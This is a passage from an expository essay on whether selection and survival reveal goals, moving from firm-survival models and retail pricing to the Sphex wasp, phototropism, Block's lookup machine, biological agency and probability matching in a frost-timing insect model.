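In Dutta and Radner's model, a cautious firm can attract investors if it is productive enough, though Friedman might have replied that they would never put money into it. Investors want a return at least as good as the market offers elsewhere, and whether only maximisers can provide it depends on how much firms differ. If the market return were 1.5 for every 1 invested, the firm would have to offer investors 75 for its initial 50. The maximiser could easily do so, and the cautious owner could too, with 16 left over. Competition for investment forces an owner to maximise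 only when the firm could not otherwise meet the market rate, so owners of more productive firms have some freedom not to.

The main exception is an economy in which anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors could then demand the best possible return, so an owner who offered less would raise no money. If copying takes any time at all, owners are again free not to maximise profit. The model also leaves out takeovers. A firm with a large, idle reserve would attract a buyer who planned to pay it out, and Dutta and Radner accept that this threat might restrain cautious owners. They do consider firms that can raise new money to avoid bankruptcy. If each rescue costs more than the last, the owner will eventually prefer to close the firm, so the conclusion holds.

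The proof concerns the very long run, which for the imaginary firm can mean many centuries. A maximiser that starts with 50 lasts about 116 years on average. It is also safer at first than a cautious firm, whose owners take 6 a year, because it withdraws nothing while its reserve is low. After ten years about 90 per cent of maximisers would still be in business, against 76 per cent of cautious firms, and the survival rates would not be equal until about year fifty. If one firm of each kind opened every year, the number of maximisers would level off at about 116 while the number of cautious firms kept growing. Even after a thousand years, roughly one firm in seven would be a maximiser, and few industries keep the same conditions for that long. The theorem refutes the claim that selection must favour maximisers, but it is little help in predicting which firms will be found in a forty-year-old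 industry.

Dutta and Radner also let owners choose how much risk to take. When a maximising owner's reserve is almost gone, the owner chooses the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, exactly as an owner who cared only about survival would. When the reserve is near *b**, the same owner chooses the highest average earnings available, whatever the risk. Someone who watched the firm only in a crisis would conclude that its owner cared most about survival.

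People do seem to want their firms to survive, even when this lowers expected earnings. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, gave laboratory subjects a cash reserve that fluctuated randomly, much like the one in Dutta and Radner's model, and let them decide when to withdraw their earnings. In some treatments, the policy that maximised expected earnings also made survival likely, and subjects moved decisively towards it. In others, that policy made bankruptcy likely, and subjects persistently kept more cash than it called for.

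Oprea's supplement to the paper rules out ordinary risk aversion as the reason subjects hoarded cash, because hoarding made their earnings more variable than they would have been under the best policy. Subjects seem to have valued survival itself. The experiment therefore suggests that cautious firms could be common even without selection, because their owners may have been trying to survive from the start.

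### Order without maximisers or selection

Some regularities that economists explain by maximisation appear even when nobody maximises and nobody goes out of business. Gary Becker showed this in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) by considering what people can afford.

If a thousand shoppers each spend 100 on tea and coffee, both priced at 10 a packet, each can buy between zero and ten packets of tea. If they divide the money at random, with all divisions equally likely, they buy an average of five packets of each. If the price of tea then rises to 20 and each shopper receives an extra 50, they can still just afford five of each. But 150 now buys at most 7.5 packets of tea or 15 of coffee, so when they again choose at random, the averages become 3.75 and 7.5. As a group, the shoppers have switched from the more expensive good to the cheaper one, as textbook theory predicts,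 although none of them compared the prices.

Becker applied the same reasoning to firms, which cannot indefinitely spend more than they take in. In the wage example, the average changed because firm A closed, whereas Becker's shoppers all remain and their average changes because the set of choices open to them changes. The result also depends on how they choose, since the average would not fall if every shopper spent the extra money on tea.

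In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested a similar idea in a market. Their traders were computer programs in a double auction, where buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets or exceeds an offer. Each buyer had a value for each unit, and each seller had a cost. The programs had no memory or strategy and named prices at random. In one version they could name any price in the permitted range, while in the other a rule prevented them from buying above their value or selling below their cost.

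Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. In five markets, the programs that could not trade at a loss achieved between 97 and almost 100 per cent, and human traders achieved between 90 and 100 per cent. Programs free to make losses did much worse, and in one market achieved only about half of the possible gains. So most of the efficiency came from the auction and the ban on losses, and little from the traders' skill. An observer who saw only the market's efficiency could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the programs wanted profit.

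Prices are a harder test. Gode and Sunder also found that the constrained programs' prices tended towards the level at which supply equals demand. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997) that this result depended on the shapes of the supply and demand curves Gode and Sunder used, and that in other markets the average price would settle elsewhere.

Suppose, for example, that every seller has one unit that cost 50, that every buyer values a unit at 150, and that there are more buyers than sellers. Shrewd buyers would outbid one another until the price was close to 150. Random traders would make deals anywhere between 50 and 150, so their average price would be well below 150. Yet every trade creates a gain of 100 whatever the price, so the market is perfectly efficient once all the sellers have sold. Cliff and Bruten concluded that traders need at least a little ability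 to adjust their prices in response to the market, and designed programs that had it.

### Plants that close and chains that do not

Actual firms tend to close when they are unprofitable, but the most profitable firms are not always the most efficient. Economists usually have to measure a plant's productivity by its revenue, which depends on both how much it makes and the price it charges. Suppose one bakery makes 110 loaves and sells them at 8 each, while another uses the same ingredients and labour to make 100 loaves and sells them at 10. The first bakery is more efficient, but it takes in less revenue.

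Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the effects of efficiency and demand on plant survival in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They used about 18,000 records of American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1997, covering eleven products that differ little between makers, such as bread, concrete and sugar. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices. Greater efficiency and stronger demand for their products both helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more.

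This supports Alchian's basic claim that realised profit decides which firms last. It is weaker evidence that the surviving firms were well managed, because strong demand may come from a plant's location or long-standing customers as well as from anything its managers did. It also does not show that the survivors were maximising profit. To show that, we would have to compare what firms earn with what they could have earned.

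Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow made this comparison for shop prices in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019). They studied 73 chains of grocers, drugstores and general retailers, with more than 9,000 shops in total. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although incomes and local competition varied widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow used the way sales responded to prices to estimate the prices that would have maximised each shop's profit. They estimated that the median chain lost about $16 million a year by not charging those prices.

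These chains have survived, and each chain's average price was broadly in line with the estimated optimum. The chains responded to differences between one chain's customers and another's, but much less to differences between their own shops. Nelson and Winter's theory would lead us to expect something like this, with head office setting one price by a routine and keeping that routine because it earns enough.

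A defender of Friedman could doubt the estimated loss, because Manne and Zywicki argue that practices which look wasteful may protect a firm from its employees' errors. Several layers of approval, for example, slow a firm down but may also stop an overconfident manager. Uniform prices might similarly protect a chain from bad local decisions, or from angering customers who find that another branch is cheaper. People in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that they worried about the brand, but also mentioned managerial inertia. Manne and Zywicki treat the persistence of such practices as a strong argument that they are efficient. That inference is weak for a large business that does other things well, because good locations or cheap supplies could easily pay for a $16 million mistake.

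### Firms that help to make their environment

Penrose also objected that firms facing an uncertain environment often try to change it, whereas Alchian's travellers could do nothing about where the petrol was. An owner who fears losing a supplier may buy the supplier, and one who fears a new competitor may lobby for a rule that keeps it out. Travellers who acted like this would club together to open a petrol station on the road they had already chosen.

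Competitors will react to such moves, and others will react in turn. Penrose thought economists knew too little about these reactions to predict which firms would finally survive. Her objection is convincing for large firms over long periods, but it weakens the wage example less, because a small firm can't do much about the general level of wages, and an economist can still say which methods a higher wage will make more expensive.

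Even without lobbying, maximisers may not be the best survivors, because each firm is part of its competitors' environment. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can gain by behaviour he calls "spiteful". The firm gives up some profit, which reduces its own chance of survival, but it hurts its maximising competitors more.

Suppose two firms share a market in which the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm makes 30 units, the price is 40 and both earn 900. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm now makes 40 units while the other still makes 30, the price falls to 30. The larger producer earns 800 and the other earns 600. Both earn less than before, but if lenders will support only the more profitable firm, the one that stopped maximising will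 survive. This depends on market power, since a firm among thousands would barely move the price and would hurt mainly itself.

A firm protected by a rule it lobbied for is still subject to selection, since it survives because of how it differs from other firms. But the firm fits its conditions partly because its own managers changed them, so Alchian's phrase about the environment adopting the survivors describes only part of what happened.

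It also affects what people may conclude from a firm's survival. Penrose complained that biological language gave the growth of large firms an "aura of 'naturalness'". According to Levallois, she was thinking of John D. Rockefeller's remark that a big business grows as a prize rose does, by the sacrifice of the buds around it. Penrose granted that Alchian's version tried to avoid such value judgements. Manne and Zywicki, however, conclude that a firm's survival gives regulators some reason to leave its practices alone. If the firm survived partly because it influenced the regulators, its survival is not independent evidence for leaving those practices alone.

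### What an old firm tells us about its managers

How much a firm's survival tells us about its managers' aims depends on what other aims they might have had. Suppose that half of all new firms are maximisers and half have cautious owners who withdraw 6 a year, with the same earnings and starting reserve as before. Maximisers will make up 54 per cent of the firms that are ten years old, 40 per cent of those that are a hundred years old, and about 2 per cent of those that are five hundred years old. Ten years in business is therefore very slight evidence that an owner is maximising profit, while a few centuries is strong evidence that he is not. If the alternative aims were different, the figures would change and might even support the opposite conclusions.

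We can learn more about an owner's goal from their withdrawals. At a reserve of 20, both a maximiser and an owner who cares only about survival would withdraw nothing. At 90, the maximiser would immediately pay out the 6 above its threshold of 84, and the other owner would keep it. But the threshold might also be a rule that a founder worked out long ago and that later managers follow without knowing the reason. They would behave like maximisers until the best threshold changed. If the firm's earnings became steadier, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, it would fall to about 36. Managers who wanted the most profit and understood how the reserve served it would then pay out the difference, while those who were only following the founder's rule would continue to hold 84.

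## A wasp, a cuckoo chick and a plant turning to light

An animal's instinct can resemble the founder's rule, because the animal may follow a routine without knowing why it works. Philosophers' favourite example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside for a moment as if to make a last inspection, then comes out and pulls it in. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that when he moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was inside, she brought it back to the entrance and went down again alone. He did this to one wasp forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

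### The wasp that often stops repeating herself

Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold the story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's routine to a computer's subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is purely mechanical. Dennett used the wasp as an example for thirty years, at first to show a mechanical explanation replacing one based on beliefs and desires. In 1984 he used it to express a fear about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

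Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, and after two or three attempts the wasps began to drag their crickets straight in. He dismissed them as a clever minority without saying why, but this suited his view that God had given each species fixed instincts. George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who favoured Darwin, then tested one wasp over several days. On the first day she took her prey straight in at the fifth opportunity, and on the last she did so after seven visits.

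A popular biology book of 1931 gave Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge listed that book among his references but reported only Fabre's result, without naming him, so readers could not easily check the story. Biologists kept testing wasps, and Keijzer describes studies by Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, whose results varied widely between species.

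| Observer | Wasp | Visits before she took the prey straight in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | None did so in one colony, even after 40; others needed only a few |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | About 4 to 7 |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | 3 or 4 at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 10 of 31 wasps did so within 15; 12 never did |

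In Brockmann's study, five of the remaining wasps gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Excluding those nine, 12 of 22 wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. If each move of the prey gave a wasp the same chance of stopping, that chance would be about 4 per cent, and roughly one wasp in five would repeat the visit forty times. Fabre's wasps belonged to another species, so this figure is only a guide, but a run of forty does not prove that a wasp could never have stopped.

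The visit may also help the wasp bring in her prey. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. Such a wasp has to learn a new way of turning before she can skip the visit. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily jam in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. If the wasp goes in to turn round, she needs to do it every time, so repeated visits don't show that she has forgotten an earlier inspection.

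Baerends and his wife found that some wasps do inspect their nests. A female *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and visits each without prey before deciding how many caterpillars to bring. The couple replaced natural nests with plaster ones so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted their deliveries to what they had found on the inspection, and the effect lasted all day and sometimes into the next. So a wasp can remember the state of several nests, even though an experimenter can make her repeat the same routine at the nest entrance twenty times.

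Keijzer offers two hypotheses for why the simpler story of the rigid wasp survived. It may have suited opposite sides, since Fabre could use it to separate insects from human minds and materialists could use it to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too. People may also stop seeing an animal as an agent once somebody else controls what it does. Keijzer's history undermines the use of the wasp as proof that insects are rigid, but Dennett's fear about free will never depended on how most wasps behave. Flexibility alone also doesn't show that the wasp represents a goal.

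### A reason that the chick may not have

Brockmann gives a good reason for the wasp's repeated visits, but the wasp need not know it. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. His best example is the cuckoo chick, which hatches in another species' nest and soon rolls the other eggs over the edge. Chicks from those eggs would have competed with it for the food its foster parents bring. The cuckoo chick has had no chance to learn this, and Dennett assumes that it has no idea of it. In the past, chicks that cleared the nest presumably got more food and left more descendants, which inherited the habit.

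Anyone who thinks a reason nobody has is not a reason can restate Dennett's claim historically, by saying that the habit spread because it removed competitors. The restatement still distinguishes this effect from others that may have come along with it, such as making the nest lighter, and it implies nothing about what goes on inside the chick.

Dennett thinks that investigators should ask how far the rationale is the chick's own, and he expects the answer to be a matter of degree. His example of the other extreme is a cold-blooded human murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why. We could test where the chick falls on this scale by putting a marble in the nest. A marble eats nothing, so a chick that wanted to remove competitors and could recognise them would have no reason to push it out. If the chick ejected the marble as readily as an egg, it would probably be pushing out anything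 of roughly the right size. If it left the marble alone, it might understand the point of ejecting eggs, or it might merely have a more discriminating reflex. It would be better evidence of understanding if a chick that could not lift an egg over a high rim found some other way to keep its rival from being fed.

The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a sharper boundary, holding that beliefs and desires explain only behaviour that an individual has learned, which would exclude the newly hatched cuckoo. Dennett replied that natural selection is also trial and error, spread over many generations. If trial and error can give meaning to a learner's internal states, it should be able to do the same for inherited ones. This is a good reply if the question is what a state is for. However, a cuckoo chick clears the nest once and never finds out whether doing so helped, so it cannot drop the behaviour as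 a learner can drop a habit that stops working.

### How a stem bends towards light

Alchian used plants as his simplest example of environmental adoption. He wrote that they grow to the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more sunlight grow faster and develop stronger feeding systems. On this account, the well-lit parts do better, like the travellers who happened to be near petrol, without any part of the plant responding to the direction of the light.

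Biologists have worked out a different explanation for phototropism, the bending of a young stem towards light. Matton, Oskam and Pierik (2026), in *Plant movements*, review the evidence, much of it from seedlings of thale cress (*Arabidopsis*). The process begins with phototropins, proteins that respond to blue light. When light comes from one side, the tissue absorbs some of it and scatters the rest, so the far side of the stem is darker. *Lights, location, action* explains that this difference in light requires air spaces between the cells of the thale cress stem.

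The phototropins are therefore more active on the lit side. Their activity repositions transporter proteins in the cell membranes, and the growth hormone auxin builds up on the shaded side. Auxin makes the cells there pump acid into their walls. The acid helps activate proteins that loosen the walls, and the water pressure inside stretches the cells. The shaded side grows longer than the lit side, so the stem bends towards the light over several hours.

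The side with less light grows faster, which is the reverse of what Alchian described. Extra nourishment can't explain the bending either, because seedlings raised in darkness also bend, before they have begun to live by photosynthesis. Red light also drives photosynthesis very effectively, yet plants bend mainly in response to blue light. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* describes an experiment in which ether suppressed the bending by disrupting the redistribution of auxin.

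Alchian's account fits the branches of a tree better. *Uniform versus Asymmetric Shading Mediates Crown Recession in Conifers* describes the common view that each branch largely supports itself, because little carbon seems to move between branches. In a dense forest, shade is a major cause of death among lower branches. A crown could therefore shift towards the light by losing badly placed branches, without any branch moving. But the tree may also make some adjustment. Duchateau, Auty and colleagues (2015), in *Models of knot and stem development in black spruce trees*, discuss evidence that trees give priority to the branches in better light, which would mean that the branches are not fully independent.

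Selection presumably produced the mechanism that bends the stem. Matton and colleagues treat phototropism as one of a plant's responses to shade, along with growing a longer stem and raising the leaves. These responses can help plants survive and reproduce in wild vegetation, and they differ between closely related species and between varieties of one crop. In a crowded field they can reduce the harvest, because the plants put resources into growth that the farmer cannot sell.

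The seedling, like the meadow plants that regrow a shorter stem after mowing, is therefore a product of selection that also adapts during its own life. If someone moves the lamp to the other side while the stem is still growing, the stem will bend the other way, whereas the drivers on Alchian's third road kept going straight when the petrol moved. Alchian was right that a plant can grow towards the sun without wanting to, but wrong to infer that the environment must have adopted it without the plant itself adapting.

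### The same end from different starting points

If a plant can adapt without wanting anything, we need another way to recognise a goal. An older test is whether a system reaches the same end from different starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* traces much of this thinking to Arturo Rosenblueth and his colleagues, who in 1943 explained purposive behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system uses signals about its distance from a goal to reduce that distance. More recent writers call success from different starting points "plasticity" and recovery from disturbance "persistence".

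A seedling passes both parts of the test. Suppose, as a simplification, that it bends at a rate proportional to the angle *A* between its tip and the light. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −*kA*, so that *A*(*t*) = *A*₀e^(−*kt*),

where *A*₀ is the starting angle. If *k* is 0.69 per hour, the angle halves every hour. A seedling that starts at 80 degrees will be at 10 after three hours, and one that starts at 40 will be at 5. If somebody then turns either pot so that the angle is 60 degrees, it will fall to 7.5 in another three hours.

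But a ball in a bowl of treacle obeys the same equation when *A* stands for a small displacement from the bottom. It reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, yet nobody thinks that being there is its goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that whatever makes the correction can vary independently of the disturbance. The ball's displacement fixes the force that brings it back, whereas in the seedling ether can stop auxin from moving while light still falls on one side. This requirement separates the seedling from the ball, but it also admits a thermostat, because someone can disconnect the heater without changing the temperature of the room.

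The test also rejects some clear cases of having a goal. Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, pointed to a cat that waits beside an empty mousehole. The cat is presumably after a mouse, but since no mouse is there, feedback has no distance to reduce. An observer could say that the cat would catch a mouse if there were one, but then the evidence for its goal has to come from its behaviour on other occasions.

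Fabre's wasp does very well on persistence. He disturbed her forty times, and each time she brought the cricket back to the same spot. If he had stopped, she would have finished the job. People took her for a machine because she stuck to one method when another would have been quicker. They wanted to see her change methods to reach the same end, which the older test doesn't require.

### One goal or a list of reflexes

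Bennett does require something like this. Under his unity condition, talk of a goal has to unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he contrasts an animal that hunts for food in many ways with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This gets the creature food, but one link between a stimulus and a movement explains everything it does, so talk of wanting food adds nothing.

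Bennett's account also allows for mistakes, so it covers Scheffler's cat, which waits beside an empty mousehole. Food need not be available every time, as long as the situation resembles, to that animal's senses, others in which it could get food by acting as it does. An empty mousehole looks and perhaps smells like an occupied one, so waiting beside it counts as the same kind of behaviour as the cat's successful hunts.

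By this standard, plants fall somewhere between the sea creature and the hunter. They bend towards blue light, and they lengthen their stems and raise their leaves when there is little red light relative to far-red, a sign of leaves nearby. Inside their cells, chloroplasts move away from light strong enough to damage them. These responses use different sensors, and "getting useful light" describes what they have in common. But several of them work through auxin and the stretching of cells, and a full list of the responses would be short.

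Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answered that, for any animal, what one theorist regards as a unifying concept another may regard as inflated shorthand for a "mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of reflexes. He thought that no system, human or otherwise, tracks what is appropriate perfectly, just as no bearing is free of friction. Engineers range from those with brilliant insights into the reasons for a design to those who adopt whatever solution occurs to them. Dennett saw only differences of degree here, and no point at which a system becomes a real intentional system.

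Attributing a goal to an animal does lead us to expect different behaviour than listing its past reflexes would. Suppose an animal has run, climbed and swum to reach food, and now it would have to dig. We can't tell from a list of its past reflexes whether it will. Bennett argues that we may expect it to dig on either of two grounds. Its ancestors may have kept a collection of mechanisms because those mechanisms got them food, in which case the collection probably includes one for digging. Or the animal may be able to learn what gets it food, and may already have learned about digging when we were not watching.

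Dennett accepted both grounds and could not see how they separated Bennett's view from his own. But the two grounds support different predictions, because learning can extend suitable behaviour to situations new to the species. Teschner watched a wasp whose nest lay on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away before she could turn and grab it. After six failures, the wasp gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs as she turned. This is a single observation, and the manoeuvre might have been an old one, but we would not expect such an addition from a list of her earlier movements.

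In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that used a list to pass for a human being in an hour's conversation. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn the machine finds one that begins with everything said so far and produces the next line. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, even though its behaviour would be as varied and appropriate as a person's, because the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. A similar machine could behave exactly like a hunting animal if its list had an entry for every sequence of sights, sounds and smells it might meet.

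The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Even for an animal that distinguished only ten situations and met one every second, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries to cover the first minute, because the animal's response might depend on everything that had happened so far. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block anticipated this reply. He was arguing about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be conceivable.

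Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Block shows that appropriate behaviour does not logically guarantee any particular kind of mechanism. But a biologist who finds an animal behaving appropriately in a vast range of circumstances can rule out a lookup table and infer that something much more compact generates the responses. This might be a represented goal, or a set of simpler processes that do not represent what they achieve. The argument is weak when an organism has few situations to deal with, because a short list of reflexes could easily fit inside a wasp or a seedling.

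### The dispute over biological agency

Some biologists and philosophers now argue that all organisms, including plants and bacteria, are agents, but they disagree about what this means. According to the survey in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Denis Walsh defines agency as the capacity to pursue a goal-state and sustain it despite disturbances, which is close to the older test. Michael Tomasello's definition is stricter, requiring the organism to control its actions by making informed decisions as a situation unfolds. Samir Okasha requires only as-if goals. He defends treating organisms as if they were agents because their evolved traits contribute to survival and reproduction.

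*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* objects that pursuing a goal does not make an organism the cause of its own behaviour. An organism's behaviour *B* may be a function of everything it senses, so that

*B* = *f*(Γ),

where Γ stands for all the sensory inputs. Negative feedback is one such function, and an engineer could program it into a robot lawnmower. If natural selection shaped *f*, then selection has in effect decided beforehand what the organism will do in each kind of situation. The seedling is a good example, since it bends wherever the lamp is, but its ancestors' history explains why it bends towards lamps at all.

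Defenders of agency can reply that some organisms respond well to conditions their ancestors never met. The paper gives this reply weight, and adds that for some decision problems with incomplete information no algorithm can always find the best policy. This second point is weaker than it seems, because an animal may follow a simple rule of thumb in such a problem, and a computer could reproduce that rule even if nothing could work out the best policy. Novelty is also hard to judge from outside. A laboratory lamp is new in the history of thale cress, but the seedling's phototropins respond to it as they would to any blue light from one side.

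The paper itself proposes that an organism acts as an agent when it has several goals and selection has not settled which should prevail. The organism then has to weigh them and choose, which breaks a symmetry between the possible courses of action. The examples are animals choosing mates and bacteria swimming towards chemicals. But a ball balanced on a ridge also breaks a symmetry when it falls to one side, so the proposal depends on showing that the organism weighs its goals rather than going one way by chance.

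DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, reject the stronger claim that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor adaptation by natural selection can explain. They argue that this claim is theoretically unsound and that there is no evidence it could advance experimental research. They think the same phenomena are better explained by feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection and operate at many scales.

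Phototropism supports this criticism. *Reversible phosphorylation of NPH3/RPT2-like proteins regulates phototropin receptor signaling* says that the steps linking the light sensor to the movement of auxin remain poorly defined. Biologists are trying to work out these steps by studying how proteins interact, and calling the seedling an agent would not tell them which proteins to study. But the criticism does not count against the more modest practice of asking what an organism would need to know or do if it had a certain goal. A wasp that wanted to feed each larva properly would need to find out how much food was left, and researchers can test whether she does so by changing the number of caterpillars in a plaster nest.

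## Behaviour that serves a lineage or a gene instead of the organism

A biologist who asks what a wasp would do if she wanted to feed her larvae is imagining a goal for the wasp. But selection can also favour behaviour that lowers an individual's expected number of offspring, or that kills some of them. If such behaviour looks purposive, it is not obvious whose purpose it would be.

### Laying early or late

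*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) models a population whose members each choose once between two options, reproduce asexually and die. Offspring inherit their parent's probability, *f*, of choosing the first option. The model assumes nothing about how an individual chooses, so it would apply even to creatures with no nervous system.

An imaginary insect lays all its eggs either early or late in spring. On average, three years in four have no late frost. In those years each early layer leaves three offspring, while late layers leave none, because their larvae hatch after the leaves have toughened and starve. In the other years frost kills every early egg, and each late layer leaves three offspring. An insect that lays early therefore leaves 2.25 offspring on average, against 0.75 for one that lays late. But a type that always lays early will die out in the first late frost, and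 there is a 94 per cent chance of one within ten years.

More generally, suppose that the first option leaves *m* offspring in good years, which have probability *p*, and none in bad years, while the second does the reverse. A large population of type *f* then multiplies by *fm* in a good year and by (1 − *f*)*m* in a bad one. Its size after many years depends on the product of these numbers, so the type that grows fastest is the one with the highest average logarithm:

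*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(*fm*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *f*)*m*).

The slope of this function is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero only when *f* = *p*. The most successful insects therefore lay early with probability 0.75, the probability of a year without frost. Psychologists call this probability matching.

| Chance of laying early | Offspring per insect, no frost | Offspring per insect, frost | Average | Growth over three good years and one frost |
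|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | dies out |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.9 times |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 8.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 times |

The matching type's *g* is about 0.536 per generation, compared with 0.405 for insects that lay early half the time. If the two types start with equal numbers and frosts come at their usual rate, the matching type will outnumber the other by about 480,000 to 1 after 100 generations. By then, the type that always lays early has a larger expected population than either, but that average comes entirely from the chance, about 1 in 3 trillion, that a century passes without a frost. Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising firms failed for a similar reason.

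The result depends on the frost striking every insect at once. If each tree instead had an independent risk of frost, a large population of early layers would multiply by about 2.25 every year and a matching population by only 1.875, so selection would favour always laying early. Selection favours different behaviour in the two cases even though an individual insect faces the same odds in both.

Exact matching also requires that insects choosing wrongly leave no offspring. By Brennan and Lo's general formula, if they leave half an offspring on average, the best probability of laying early rises to 0.85. If they leave one, always laying early is best.

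### What the late layer seems to want

An observer who knew the odds and watched one insect lay late might conclude that it overestimated the risk of frost, or that it liked variety. Its sisters would seem to have different beliefs or tastes, although all of them had inherited the same *f*. The observer might also think the insect was sacrificing its own prospects for its lineage. Cooper and Kaplan, who described this kind of "adaptive coin-flipping" in 1982, interpreted it as a form of altruism.

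Treating the lineage as the agent predicts the behaviour well, because the lineage spreads its risk like an investor who divides money between two stocks. But Brennan and Lo note that the biologist Alan Grafen has interpreted such cases differently, by changing the measure of an individual's success. One way is to count an insect's offspring as a share of the next generation. In a matching population, numbers multiply by 2.25 in a good year, so an early layer's three offspring give it 3/2.25, or 1.33, times the average share. This happens three years in four, so laying early averages 1. In a frost year the population shrinks to 0.75 of its size, so a late layer's three offspring give it 3/0.75, or 4, times the average share. This happens one year in four, so laying late also averages 1, and by this measure the late layer gives up nothing.

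If the population laid early 90 per cent of the time, laying late would be worth 2.5 and laying early only 0.83. We can predict the direction of selection by treating each insect as if it wanted the largest expected share of the next generation. But this as-if goal predicts less than the lineage's does. It would also be met if three-quarters of the insects always laid early and the rest always laid late, even though the first spring would wipe out one group or the other. To explain why each insect's own behaviour is random, we have to follow the lineage over many years.

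If frosts became much rarer, selection would favour insects with a higher *f*. Brennan and Lo point out that a fast-breeding population would then seem to be learning about its environment, and its members might even seem to be communicating, because their behaviour would become more alike. Brennan and Lo call this learning by the population, because no individual learns during its life. As with Alchian's travellers, the change can happen only if some of the better-suited types remain.

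### Matching in animals and people

Brennan and Lo cite reports of probability matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, and in people since 1951. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly guesses which of two lights will come on. If one light comes on 75 per cent of the time, someone who always guesses that light will be right 75 per cent of the time, but someone who matches, guessing it 75 per cent of the time, will be right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

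This resembles the model's result, but the experimenter can choose any odds, and a subject who matches must adjust to them, which an insect born with an *f* of 0.75 could not do. At most, the model explains why selection might have favoured some method of learning that leads to matching. Rivas (2011) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce matching. Suppose that after each trial a subject moves its probability of choosing the first light a tenth of the way towards whichever light came on. If the probability is now *f*, its average after the next trial will be 0.9*f* + 0.1 × 0.75, which equals *f* only when *f* is 0.75. The subject ends up matching because of how it learns, regardless of what happened to its ancestors.

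The experiments are also very different from the conditions in the model. Brennan and Lo accept that their theory predicts nothing when a choice doesn't affect reproduction, and guessing lights for small sums of money presumably doesn't. They also treat probability matching as the same thing as the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's "matching law", under which animals divide their responses between two sources in proportion to the rewards they get from each. But an animal that always uses the better source also obeys Herrnstein's law, since it directs all its responses to that source and gets all its rewards there, so evidence for the law is not always evidence for probability matching.

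*To maximize or randomize?* reports an experiment with real money that gives the theory some support: people's tendency to randomise varied with the payoffs as evolutionary models predict. However, people who had studied probability or statistics randomised more, as did those who thought they had found a pattern. Someone looking for a pattern may be trying to get every guess right, a goal of their own that is unrelated to spreading a lineage's risk. The theory has also become harder to test, because in a later version of the model, described in *An evolutionary model of bounded rationality and intelligence*, matching can evolve even when individuals' risks are independent, if individuals have some ability to improve their genetic success.

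### A chromosome that disables other sperm

In the insect model, an individual passes everything it has inherited to all its offspring, so its genes spread or die out together. Sexual reproduction changes this, because a parent normally passes each of its two versions of a gene to only half its offspring. A version that gets into more than half can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it.

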